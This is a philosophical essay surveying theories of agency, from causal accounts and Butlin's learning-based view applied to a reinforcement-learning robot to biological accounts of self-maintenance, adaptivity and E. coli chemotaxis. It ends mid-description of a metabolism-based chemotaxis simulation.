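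Whether an optimiser guides its movements depends on when it optimises. A program could calculate the best sequence of motor commands, send them all and stop checking its sensors. It might score perfectly in a still tank, but it would not correct the robot's course if someone stirred the water, so it would not be guiding the robot in Frankfurt's sense. A robot that checks its position at every step does correct its course, but so does a thermostat, and Frankfurt did not think correction was enough. When a person's pupils adjust to the light, a mechanism in her body guides them, but *she* does not. With a person, we know whose guidance we are asking about. With the robot, we first have to answer Wong's question of whether the system can act at all. Guidance is therefore more useful for distinguishing an agent's actions from its other movements than for deciding which things are agents.

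Grigore (2025), in *Explaining Actions*, finds a related difficulty in the philosopher Arthur Collins's theory that an action compensates for something the agent perceives as lacking, much as a helmsman corrects a ship's course or a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. She argues that the theory needs a clearer account of what counts as compensating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* list several causal theorists who hold that their theory can explain Frankfurt's idea of guidance, for instance because an intention can keep steering a movement after starting it. If they are right, guidance is missing from Davidson's account but compatible with it.

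### Where is the agent in the causal story?

David Velleman objected in 1992 that even a well-behaved causal chain leaves the agent out. A desire and a belief cause an intention, the intention causes a movement, and the person seems to be only the place where these events happen. Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, he replies more and more sharply, and they part in anger. He later realises that he had formed a wish to end the friendship, and that this wish had produced his replies. The wish was in his mind and caused words that served it, yet he may feel that his resentment, rather than he himself, produced them.

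A person can disown almost any motive in this way. Velleman therefore looked for a motive that she could not disown and that could play the agent's role in causing action. He settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Michael Bratman instead gives that role to a person's long-term policies about which of her desires to treat as reasons.

Mele replies that a desire cannot be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. For Mele, the agent is the human being who acts, so the man who quarrelled with his friend did take part in the quarrel, but in a defective way. Mele seems right about the minimum needed for action. People do many things half-heartedly or without understanding their motives, and these are still things they do. Velleman's account is more convincing as a description of what people can do at their best.

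Principles are central to Christine Korsgaard's account of agency. She thinks a person makes herself into a single agent, instead of a collection of competing impulses, by acting on principles she can endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups her with philosophers who think we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do. Many other philosophers find this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain how anyone can control anything in a world where physical events account for every movement.

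An optimiser meets neither Velleman's standard nor Korsgaard's. It cannot reject its utility function, because any standard it used to reject a score would itself be part of what it maximises. It may be more unified than most people, but only because a programmer or a training process made it so. Spiders and bacteria presumably fail as well, so these standards are more plausible as conditions for being a person than for being an agent.

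In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) raise a worry like Velleman's about organisms in general. If a belief or a set of nerve signals inside an animal wholly determines what it does, there seems to be nothing left for the animal itself to cause. They answer that a living thing is a pattern of processes that sustain one another, so it is unclear how anyone could pick out a few parts as the real cause. In the robot, an engineer can point to the line of code that contains the scores. The contrast with organisms is less sharp for a trained neural network, whose behaviour may depend on millions of connections.

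### Agents without intentions

In *Agency*, a short book on the current debate, Pacherie (2026) argues that philosophers have usually started from intentional human action, and that this makes it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary. She then asks what minimal conditions simpler behaviour must meet to count as agency. One way to include simpler behaviour, such as a spider's, is to treat the causal theory as an account of intentional agency only, and to allow that there are more basic kinds.

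Philosophers disagree about what the basic kinds of agency require. According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the results of the different things it might do, and artificial systems can have this ability too. The robot qualifies because it compares the expected results of approaching and staying put, but the bacterium probably does not.

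Tyler Burge, by contrast, holds in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) that the simplest agents need not represent anything. Their behaviour must be coordinated and must belong to the whole organism, not just to one of its parts. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, is active in this sense when it swims by beating the tiny hairs that cover it, whereas a person whose stomach is digesting lunch is not thereby doing anything. Such behaviour can succeed or fail by what Burge calls *natural norms*, which depend on the behaviour's function in the organism's life and which the organism need not understand. The robot's turn towards the sugar is a coordinated movement of the whole machine, so it meets the first part of Burge's condition. It is much less clear that the turn has a function for the robot, as opposed to its designer.

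Fred Dretske, who wrote about this in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999) and several earlier works, required that an agent's internal states control its behaviour because of what they mean. When a soprano shatters a glass, the sound breaks it and the meaning of the words makes no difference. In an agent, the meaning has to make a difference. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives Dretske's conditions for an output B to be an action:

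- The system has an internal state R that correlates with some feature E of its environment.
- It learns to do B when it is in R.
- The correlation between R and E is part of the reason why it learns this.

On Dretske's view, a system acts only if its internal states came to control its behaviour through learning. A bird that finds red pellets tasty may learn to peck at them. Some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and because of this correlation, learning connects the state to pecking. Dretske says that the bird now pecks because it thinks there are red pellets in front of it. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heater, but an engineer made the connection. Evolution made the connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Neither the thermostat nor the plant therefore acts. A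 robot with a hand-written policy fails Dretske's requirement for the same reason as the thermostat, while one that learned its policy may meet it.

Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning instead of evolution or design. One could reply that without this requirement thermostats and plants would be agents, but Butlin admits that this is unsatisfying, since it only restates the verdict Dretske wanted. The bacterium makes the problem worse. It responds to sugar because of what its receptors detect, but it inherited the response, so the learning requirement seems to exclude it along with the plant.

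Steward requires that an agent be able to refrain from doing what it does. Oxygen and water have the power to rust iron, but they cannot refrain from rusting it when the conditions are right. She calls this a *one-way* power, borrowing a distinction from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. A person who can raise her arm has a *two-way* power, because she can also leave it where it is, even if everything else about the situation stays the same. Steward thinks many animals have two-way powers too. Instinct gives a dog its general goals, but the dog settles whether to urinate now or chase the stick someone has just thrown.

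An optimiser could hardly meet this condition. If approaching has the highest expected value, the robot can stay put only by ceasing to optimise. When two actions tie, it can take either, and a designer could let a random number generator break the tie, but then the outcome would depend on the generator and not be up to the robot in Steward's sense. Her opponents say that human brains are no different, because cells and chemicals have only one-way powers. If they are right, her condition excludes people as well as robots. She therefore needs a claim about how animals work that many philosophers and scientists reject.

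### When training makes an agent

Butlin argues that some artificial systems are already agents. He starts from Dretske's conditions but thinks a system can meet them without being an agent. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it gave a probability to each category, and a learning algorithm then used the correct label to adjust its connections and reduce the error. Some pattern of activity inside AlexNet came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation, training connected the pattern to the label "panda". This satisfies Dretske's conditions, yet AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything.

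Butlin traces this to the fact that AlexNet's labels have no effect on which picture it sees next. In reinforcement learning, what the system does now affects the situations it will face later, and the reward doesn't tell it what the correct output would have been. On his *instrumental view*, something is an agent if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs, as the result of a process that includes learning.
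2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process has the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback across whole episodes of interaction.

The robot can illustrate this if it has to pay 1 point for each sensor reading. As before, food is worth +10 and toxin −20, both are equally likely, and the sensor is 80 per cent accurate. Taking a reading never earns anything in itself. One common training method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each step, it moves this estimate in the direction of the error

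R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ the discount factor, s′ the new situation, and a′ the action that currently looks best there. From experience, the robot learns the values worked out earlier, about 4 points for approaching after a "food" reading and 0 for staying put after a "toxin" reading. If the robot may take only one reading and doesn't discount later rewards, its estimate for taking it will settle at around

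−1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

Staying put without a reading is worth 0, and approaching without one is worth −5. The robot therefore learns to give up some reward for a reading because of what the reading leads to. This is the instrumental behaviour Butlin has in mind. If the robot received readings automatically, at no loss of reward, and every trial ended with one choice, it could still learn the best response to each reading. But it would not be learning to use its own outputs to change its later inputs, so by Butlin's test it would be no more of an agent than AlexNet.

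On this view, a rational optimiser is not necessarily an agent. A program that finds the best plan using a model supplied by its programmer is not an agent, because it has not learned anything. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, presumably is an agent. It remains one after training ends, because its moves still result from that training. Kenton and colleagues' definition, by contrast, usually stops applying to a system once its policy is fixed. A language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, since its predictions during training do not affect the text it sees next. Bacteria probably do not qualify, for lack of learning. Butlin might welcome that result, since he says it would count in favour of his view if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not.

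The emphasis on history means that a second robot could behave identically to the first and yet not be an agent, if an engineer trained it to copy the first by showing it the correct action in every situation. Butlin accepts this odd consequence. He also accepts that a "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent straight away. He argues that an action is an output with a certain kind of cause, and that the second robot's outputs have a different cause. This is consistent, but it is hard to believe that a swampman who climbs out of the water and starts talking is not yet an agent.

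Butlin argues that a history of learning can give a whole system a standard by which its actions succeed or fail. The best objection is that the robot's goal was imposed by its designer, whereas Tomczyk, following theorists of biological autonomy, says that an agent must be the source of its own norms. If the designer had swapped the rewards, the same training would have produced a robot that sought out toxin, and Butlin's account would make that robot an agent too.

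A defender of Butlin can point out that the bird did not choose its rewards either, because evolution shaped what it finds tasty. If the bird is an agent, then a system can be an agent even when its goals come from outside. The objector needs another difference between the bird and the robot. An obvious candidate is that eating keeps the bird alive, including the parts of it that learn.

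## Living things as agents: self-maintenance and its conditions

Some theorists of biology hold that an organism is an agent because its own activity keeps it in existence, as eating does for a bird. Their simplest example is a single cell.

### How a cell keeps itself going

A cell and its membrane maintain each other, as do a cell and its enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The cell uses energy from sugar to build enzymes, some of which speed up the reactions that break sugar down. Enzymes decay and membranes leak, so the cell has to keep replacing both, and it can do so only through the reactions they make possible.

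Maturana and Varela called this *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-making. A system is autopoietic if it is a network of processes producing components that keep the network running and set it apart from its surroundings. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio describe the circle in more physical terms, as *closure of constraints*. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, the way a pipe channels water or an enzyme channels a reaction. A set of constraints has closure if each one is produced or repaired by another in the set and also helps to produce or repair another. Pipes lack closure because the water does nothing to make or repair them. Fulda explains in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that Moreno and Mossio use "agency" for the work of those constraints, such as a bacterium's flagellum,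 that regulate the system's interactions with its environment.

The processes in a cell are also *precarious*, which means that each would die out without the others. A rock can lie in a desert for a million years without doing anything, but an active cell that stopped repairing itself would fall apart. (Some bacteria form dormant spores that last for years with almost no activity, so precariousness is partly a matter of timescale.)

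In *Investigations* (2000), Stuart Kauffman defined an autonomous agent as a self-reproducing system that performs at least one thermodynamic work cycle. Such a cycle uses energy to do work and then returns the system to its starting state. In a steam engine, expanding steam pushes a piston, and the engine then resets for the next stroke. The engine needs a cylinder to confine the steam so that it pushes the piston, and somebody had to do work to build that cylinder. A cell does the work of building its own equivalent of the cylinder. The steam engine is not an agent on Kauffman's definition because it does not reproduce.

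It is not clear why reproduction should matter, though. A mule is usually sterile, yet it acts as much as a horse does.

### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, also start from the cell but do not require reproduction. They derive three conditions for agency from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm.

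*Individuality* means that the system sets itself apart from its surroundings. An observer may group a desk, a lamp and a computer as "the workplace", but nothing in these objects makes them a single system. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent always needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some systems must set themselves apart, but not that every agent must. People could set themselves apart and then draw a robot's boundary.

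*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its activity. One way to test this is to ask whose energy drives the movement. But a gliding bird uses the wind's energy, and gliding is still something it does. Another way is to look for changes in the system that reliably come before changes in its surroundings. But apart from a split second at the edge, someone diving off a cliff interacts with air and gravity in much the same way as someone falling off it. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore propose that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. If S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions on their interaction, then

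dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The equations for S and E treat the system and the environment alike. The asymmetry is in the equation for Δp, in which the system's own state changes some of the conditions, p, during a period T. For example, the diver uses her muscles to change her conditions from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable. Their test for the source of an action therefore still depends partly on the observer.

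*Normativity* means that the system regulates its activity by a norm of its own. Unlike the law of gravity, a norm can be violated, as when a bacterium fails to reach food. In the simplest case, the norm comes from precariousness, because the network can continue only under some conditions, and these do not depend on what an observer thinks.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to these cases:

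| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They then define the kind of organisation that would meet all three conditions. A system is an agent, with respect to a particular interaction with its environment, if it has both of these features:

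1. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. The network also depends on certain conditions in its environment.
2. It changes the constraints on the interaction in a way that helps to maintain some of those processes.

Because the definition applies to one interaction at a time, the kitten is not an agent when it is warmed but may be one when it crawls towards its mother.

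The definition does not mention chemistry, and Barandiaran and colleagues say it is not restricted to living organisms. The processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, as long as they sustain one another. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from protocells to humans. He points out that a whispered word, carrying about a billionth of a joule, can send millions of people to another country, whereas moving them by external force would take at least a billion joules. He thinks explaining this gap requires a special kind of causation, in which norms replace laws. But pressing a detonator also releases far more energy than it takes, so the gap alone does not distinguish agents from other systems with stored energy and a trigger.

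### A flame, a protocell and two machines

A candle flame melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, and the heat melts more wax. Each process depends on another and would stop without it, so the flame arguably has the first feature in the definition. But it is not an agent, because it does not regulate its exchanges with the air or the wax. If a draught could put it out, the flame bends but does nothing to protect itself.

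A protocell is a simple forerunner of a cell, such as a bubble of fatty molecules enclosing a set of reactions. Suppose the reactions make new membrane, but water seeps in whenever the contents become too salty. This protocell maintains itself for a while, but it may burst, and it does nothing to prevent this. If the reactions also build and power a pump that pushes salt out when too much collects inside, the protocell is an agent, because it regulates what crosses its membrane and so helps to keep itself whole. The pump may be no more sophisticated than a thermostat, but it helps to preserve the same system that builds it.

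A thermostat changes how the heater affects the room, but whoever turned the dial set its target temperature. If it were installed in an Arctic hut, where its case would crack if the heater stayed off, switching the heater on would help preserve the thermostat. It would still not be an agent, because its metal strip and wires do not need one another's activity to continue existing.

AlphaZero fails in a similar way. Winning or losing a game does not help or harm the processes that keep it running. Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems which only optimise a function fixed from outside should not serve as models of agency. On their account, a better score would not make AlphaZero more of an agent.

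### Failing without dying

Many failures are not fatal. An animal that lunges at an insect and misses has failed at something, but it will probably survive. Fulda argues that such failures are a problem for any theory that identifies an organism's goals with what it needs to stay in existence. Barandiaran and colleagues can partly answer this because they allow norms to come in degrees and do not require every threat to be immediate, so a missed meal can count as a failure because it leaves the animal slightly closer to starving.

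This answer works less well for a neutrophil, a white blood cell that chases and engulfs bacteria. Fulda notes that it does this to protect the body, not to feed itself. The neutrophil does the chasing, and it is odd to deny that it is an agent while accepting that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is one. This counts against the reply that the whole body is the agent and the neutrophil only a part of it.

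Fulda also argues that self-maintenance does not explain the flexibility of goal-directed behaviour. A bacterium reaches glucose through a particular chain of chemical events, but if the glucose had been elsewhere, the bacterium would have moved differently. Fulda therefore considers Denis Walsh's alternative account, on which a goal is a state that a system tends to reach across a range of conditions by adjusting what it does. Fulda proposes to combine the two accounts by identifying agency through behaviour and using closure of constraints to explain how organisms physically achieve it. Physicists similarly identify viscosity by how a liquid flows and explain it by the liquid's molecules.

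The combination makes sense of the animal and the insect, but requiring flexible behaviour does not exclude guided missiles. Fulda excludes them because their designers set their goals, so the theory still needs to explain when a goal belongs to the system.

### Control without self-maintenance

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, count bacteria as agents without requiring them to maintain themselves. They think something is goal-directed when a larger structure around it, which they call a *field*, guides it. Polarised light in the sky, for example, guides a dung beetle away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal its ball. When researchers blocked beetles' view of the sky with shields, the beetles could no longer find their way. On this theory, even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it.

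The rock is hardly an agent, though, since all its guidance comes from outside. In an agent, the guiding field and the thing it guides are both parts of the system. Babcock and McShea compare a swimmer caught in a rip current with one who swims out to sea to escape noisy children. Both move away from the shore, but only the second swimmer's wants guide her. The more layers of internal control a system has, the more agency it usually has, so a beetle has more than a bacterium and a person more than a beetle.

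The theory implies that a hurricane has some agency, because its rotation directs the formation of its eye. It also implies that a bacterium has more agency when no food gradient guides it, even though it will eventually starve. Babcock and McShea accept this and say that organisms do best when they give up some control to their environment. They expect Moreno and Mossio would not count the bacterium's wandering as agency, because it does not contribute to self-maintenance at that moment. But wandering makes a bacterium more likely to find food, so a defender of self-maintenance could count it as a search.

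Babcock and McShea make a good case that control comes in degrees and does not require life. Their theory also seems to imply that a robot with many layers of control has considerable agency, whether or not anything can go well or badly for it. Counting layers of control does not explain why a bacterium has a stake in what it does and a thermostat has none.

### Does biology need the concept?

Some biologists and philosophers would prefer to drop the concept of biological agency. In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (2024), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne criticise the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms, calling it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. In their view, apparent goal-directedness in simple organisms is adaptation. A bacterium seeks food because its ancestors left more offspring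 by doing so, and its body contains the mechanisms that selection favoured. They add that a goal can explain behaviour only if researchers can detect it separately from that behaviour. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all life risks implying a hidden self-awareness.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that DiFrisco and Gawne mistake agency, which is a phenomenon, for a rival theory. Biologists can explain photosynthesis by describing how molecules absorb light and pass on electrons, but this does not make photosynthesis any less real. Natural selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but it does not predict which way a particular hare will turn or when a tired fox will give up. Predicting that requires knowing how the animal combines information about its surroundings with its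 own condition. Ball thinks a theory of agency could identify what such decisions have in common across species. He also accepts that some supporters of the concept have claimed too much for it.

Ball is right that an evolutionary explanation does not replace an account of how an animal makes decisions. But he chooses a poor example when he treats a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing its target in much the same way as a fox pursues a hare. Phages cannot swim and generally reach bacteria by drifting into them, so the example supports DiFrisco and Gawne's warning about seeing pursuit where there is none.

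Their complaint about the lack of a research programme is also partly justified. Ball (2023) acknowledged in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* that agency lacks widely accepted models or theories. Researchers understand the chemistry of photosynthesis in detail, but they still disagree about whether hurricanes are agents. The concept of agency is useful for asking how organisms set priorities and correct mistakes, but no one has yet shown that it can produce answers that physiology and neuroscience would not.

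The concept of agency may be useful without describing anything real. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman distinguish realists, who think agency exists in nature, from biologists who use it as convenient shorthand for natural selection. They defend a third view, taken from Immanuel Kant, that scientists cannot do without the idea of organisms as agents but should not take it literally, the way they would take a claim about mass. On their view, we see organisms as having purposes because we are rational agents ourselves.

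Desmond and Huneman doubt that past selection can replace talk of agency when an organism adapts to conditions its ancestors never met, because selection cannot have favoured that particular response. But it could have favoured a general ability to learn, and the organism's mechanisms and present circumstances might explain why that ability produced this response. Their argument therefore shows that past selection alone cannot explain the response, but it does not show that an explanation must refer to purposes.

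### Staying viable and doing best

Desmond and Huneman define an agent as a system that has a purpose, maximises how far it achieves that purpose as its environment changes, and is itself a cause of the result. The last condition excludes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. This definition makes optimising necessary for agency, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require only that a system's regulation help to maintain the system.

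The difference is between getting as much as possible of something and staying within limits. If x(t) is the organism's condition at time t and K is the set of conditions in which it can continue to exist, staying viable means

x(t) ∈ K at every time t

Suppose a cell has 6 units of stored energy, uses 2 a day, and dies when it has none left. A safe patch supplies 2 units every day, so a cell that feeds there stays at 6. A risky patch supplies 8 units on half of the days, at random, and nothing on the others. It supplies twice as much on average, 4 units a day, but a cell that feeds there has a one in eight chance of getting nothing for the first three days and starving. A cell that maximises its average intake will therefore choose the risky patch, even though it is more likely to die there.

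To be an agent, an organism does not have to maximise its chance of survival either. A cell at the risky patch could have chosen better, but it is still regulating its feeding in a way that helps to maintain it. By the same reasoning, *E. coli* can be an agent despite using so little of the information available to it.

Natural selection can still favour organisms that do more than survive. Behavioural ecologists often model animals as maximising *inclusive fitness*, which counts an animal's own offspring and those of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. The behaviour that maximises fitness may be fatal, as when Pacific salmon stop feeding, swim upriver to spawn, and die soon afterwards. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that an animal's norms need not all come from biological survival, because patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves too. They could then count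 the salmon's last journey as agency, but only by loosening the connection between agency and staying alive.

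## What makes something good or bad for the system itself

Dying after spawning is bad for a salmon if the standard is its own survival, but not if the standard is its number of offspring. An observer can't settle which standard applies by picking a measure, because an observer can score a salmon on anything, including its market price. For a state to be good or bad *for the salmon*, facts about the salmon have to fix the standard, so that when two observers disagree, at least one of them is mistaken. The salmon must also be able to fall short of the standard, which rules out cases like a planet following its orbit.

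The robot in the tank does not seem to have a standard of this kind, since neither sugar nor toxin affects it. For living things, philosophers and biologists have proposed three sources of such a standard: continued existence, the natural selection of ancestors, and feeling. All three imply that finding dinner is good for a hungry dog, but they have different implications for the bacterium and for creatures that die for others.

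### Alive, dead and getting worse

Jonas, who thought that cybernetics had failed to explain purpose, looked for it in metabolism. Unlike a stone, an organism has to keep replacing its matter, so its existence depends on its own activity, which can fail. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism has a concern for its own existence. The organisational account, which Moreno and Mossio defend, keeps the outline of this argument but drops the appeal to lived experience. It bases a system's norms on the conditions its parts need to keep maintaining one another.

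In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela combined Jonas's idea with autopoiesis and argued that a system which makes itself thereby has a purpose. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, replied that self-making is not enough. A network of processes either keeps producing itself or it doesn't. If K is the set of conditions in which it can continue, and x is its present condition, then autopoiesis supplies only this standard:

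v(x) = 1 if x is in K, and 0 if it is not

The cell that uses 2 units of energy a day and dies when it has none left is just as alive with 1 unit in store as with 6. An observer can see that the cell is close to death at 1 unit, but the definition of autopoiesis doesn't require it to respond any differently. If the only standard is whether the cell is alive or dead, sugar is no better than plain water for a cell that will survive the next hour in either.

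Di Paolo therefore added a requirement, *adaptivity*. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that take it towards the edge of K from changes that take it away, at least when the edge is near, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. If m is the distance to the edge, the system has to respond to whether m is falling or rising, so "worse" and "better" correspond to a difference in what the system does, not only to one that an observer can measure. Of the two protocells described earlier, the one that makes membrane but cannot pump out salt has only the two-valued standard, while the one with the pump has a graded standard. *Pregnant Agencies* (Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher, 2020) separates adaptivity from agency. An adaptive organism may adjust only its own internal processes to a change outside, and it becomes an agent when it also regulates its exchanges with the environment.

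Adaptivity without self-maintenance would not be enough to give a system a norm of its own. This is why the thermostat in the Arctic hut has none, even though its switching protects it.

De Pinedo García (2020), in *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*, has a more basic objection. He argues that calling a pond a better environment for a frog evaluates the pond, while saying that it contains a lot of a certain protein describes it, even if the protein is what makes the pond better. He adapts an argument from G. E. Moore, who held that "pleasant" and "good" differ in meaning because someone who learns that a thing is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Likewise, someone who learns that sugar prolongs a cell's existence can still ask whether that is good for the cell. De Pinedo García is willing to evaluate frogs and plants in this way, but he denies that doing so reveals an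 extra fact about them. He also doubts that talk of "better or worse for it" is enough to distinguish living things from everything else.

Di Paolo has an answer to the last point. Wax prolongs a candle flame, but the flame does nothing about a shortage of wax. The argument from Moore is harder to answer. A cell's adaptivity shows which way it steers, whatever an observer prefers, but doesn't prove that continuing to exist is good for the cell. A defender can say that no deeper sense of "good for" exists at this level of life. That may be true, but it is a decision about how to use the words.

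### Selected ancestors

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan gave a historical account of function. She argued that a thing's function is, roughly, whatever its ancestors did that explains why the thing has been copied. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals leave offspring with hearts, so only the pumping is a function. A bad outcome is then a failure to do what past copies succeeded in doing.

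This appeal to ancestry handles failure better than the organisational account does. A deformed heart that has never pumped contributes nothing to keeping its owner alive, so it is hard to say from its present contribution alone that pumping is its job, but its ancestry makes this clear. Nor does success have to be common. Very few sperm reach an egg, but their tails are still for fertilising eggs.

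The weakness is that a function need not be good for the organism that has it. In some fruit flies, a stretch of chromosome spreads by disabling the sperm that carry its rival. By Millikan's test, its function is to disable those sperm, because that is why copies of it exist, yet it damages the fertility of the male that carries it. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, raises a related problem for anyone who assumes that an organism's function is to survive and reproduce. The ancestors of the cells in our bodies once lived and reproduced alone, and we cannot explain how they became parts of a larger thing with its own function by starting from that function. There are also many ways to survive and reproduce, so that aim alone does not explain why an organism has the parts it has.

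### Feeling

On the third view, nothing can be good or bad for a system that cannot feel. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because it would suffer, while a stone has no such interest. This view explains why harm matters. The other two do not make clear, for example, why running out of energy would be bad for a cell that feels nothing.

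The usual objection to the view that only things that feel can be better or worse off is that drought is bad for an oak. A defender of the view can compare this to saying that rust is bad for a car, which only means that it is bad for the people who want to drive. But the comparison doesn't quite work. Weedkiller is bad for a dandelion even when everybody wants the dandelion dead, so what is bad for it does not seem to depend on anyone's wishes. The defender then has to say that "bad for the dandelion" only describes how the plant is growing. That is a possible position, and it implies that nothing bacteria do is good or bad for them unless they feel, which nobody has shown.

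### How *E. coli* finds its way

The first two grounds give different answers about the bacterium, and biologists can test the difference because they know in unusual detail how *E. coli* steers. The cell is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and has several rotating filaments, called flagella. When the motors that drive them turn counter-clockwise, the cell swims in a fairly straight line, called a *run*. When they turn clockwise, it *tumbles* on the spot and sets off in a new direction. The physicists Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells under a microscope in 1972, and *Cellular Motility*, a set of lecture slides by Lecuit, reproduces one of their tracks. In 29.5 seconds the cell made 26 runs at an average speed of 21 micrometres a second, so it turned about once a second, after swimming about ten times its own length. After the shortest tumbles, the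 new direction differs from the old one by an average of 62 degrees, compared with the 90 expected if it were completely random.

A cell this small can hardly compare the water at its two ends. If the concentration of sugar rises by 1 per cent every 10 micrometres, the difference between the front and back of the cell is only 0.2 per cent. After the cell swims straight towards the source for a second, however, the concentration around it has risen by about 2 per cent. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that *E. coli* compares concentrations over time. When they suddenly mixed cells into a stronger solution of an attractant, with no gradient, the cells swam smoothly for a while, as they do when heading towards an attractant.

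The comparison requires a memory, and Hazelbauer (2012), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, explains how the cell's chemistry supplies one:

1. Five kinds of receptor in the membrane bind substances outside, or proteins that have already picked them up. One kind binds serine directly, for instance, and another aspartate.
2. Receptors with nothing bound to them keep an enzyme called CheA active. CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which then attaches to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
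3. An attractant that binds to a receptor quiets CheA. Less CheY carries phosphate, the cell tumbles less often, and a run in a good direction lasts longer.
4. Other enzymes then slowly attach chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity even though the attractant is still there.

The fourth step lags about four seconds behind the third, so the tags reflect conditions a few seconds ago, while the binding reflects current conditions. If the concentration is rising, the tags have not caught up and the cell keeps running. If it stays the same, the tags catch up and the cell tumbles at its normal rate, however much sugar the water contains.

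The cell responds to the direction of change in its receptors. This looks very much like adaptivity, but Di Paolo's definition concerns changes in the cell's own prospects of survival.

### Attraction without benefit

In the 1960s many biologists thought that bacteria sense the energy they get from food, in which case the two kinds of change would be closely connected. The biochemist Julius Adler tested this idea in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969). He put a fine glass tube containing a solution of some chemical into a drop of liquid full of *E. coli*, left it for an hour, and counted the cells inside. (He did this by spreading the contents of the tube on a plate and counting the colonies that had grown by the next day.)

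Some of Adler's bacteria were mutants that lacked three enzymes needed to use the sugar galactose, but they still swam strongly towards it. Ordinary *E. coli* also swam towards chemicals that closely resembled its usual attractants, even though it could hardly use them. Conversely, cells that grew well on glycerol ignored a tube full of it, as the botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer had noticed in 1888. Adler's neatest case was serine, which *E. coli* converts into pyruvate on the way to extracting energy from it. The bacteria swam strongly towards serine but not at all towards pyruvate, although they burned pyruvate readily when they had it. The pyruvate was not paralysing them, because they still responded to other attractants in its presence.

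Adler concluded that the cells detect the substances themselves. As Hazelbauer puts it, the response was "independent of benefit".

A mutant that heads for galactose is making a mistake by the standard of its own survival. It spends energy reaching a sugar that will not feed it, and it may miss something that would. A defender of the organisational account can welcome this result, because a standard must be possible to violate. The difficulty is that nothing in the receptor system detects the mistake. A starving mutant will keep making long runs towards galactose as long as the concentration rises, just as a well-fed one would.

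Millikan's account explains why the receptor responds to galactose. Cells that swam towards it could usually eat it, and they left more descendants. In the mutant, the swimming still does what it did in those ancestors, but the enzymes are missing. If this explanation is complete, the receptors' response is judged by what helped the lineage reproduce, and the cell's own survival matters only because, in the past, cells that survived left more descendants on average. Adler's results are therefore a problem for the claim that *E. coli* steers by its own needs.

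### Steering by metabolism

Barandiaran and Di Paolo, two of the theorists behind the three conditions for agency, answered with a simulation. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, built artificial cells that have no receptors. Each cell contains a single catalyst, which it makes from one substance that supplies material and another that supplies energy:

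material + energy source → catalyst + waste

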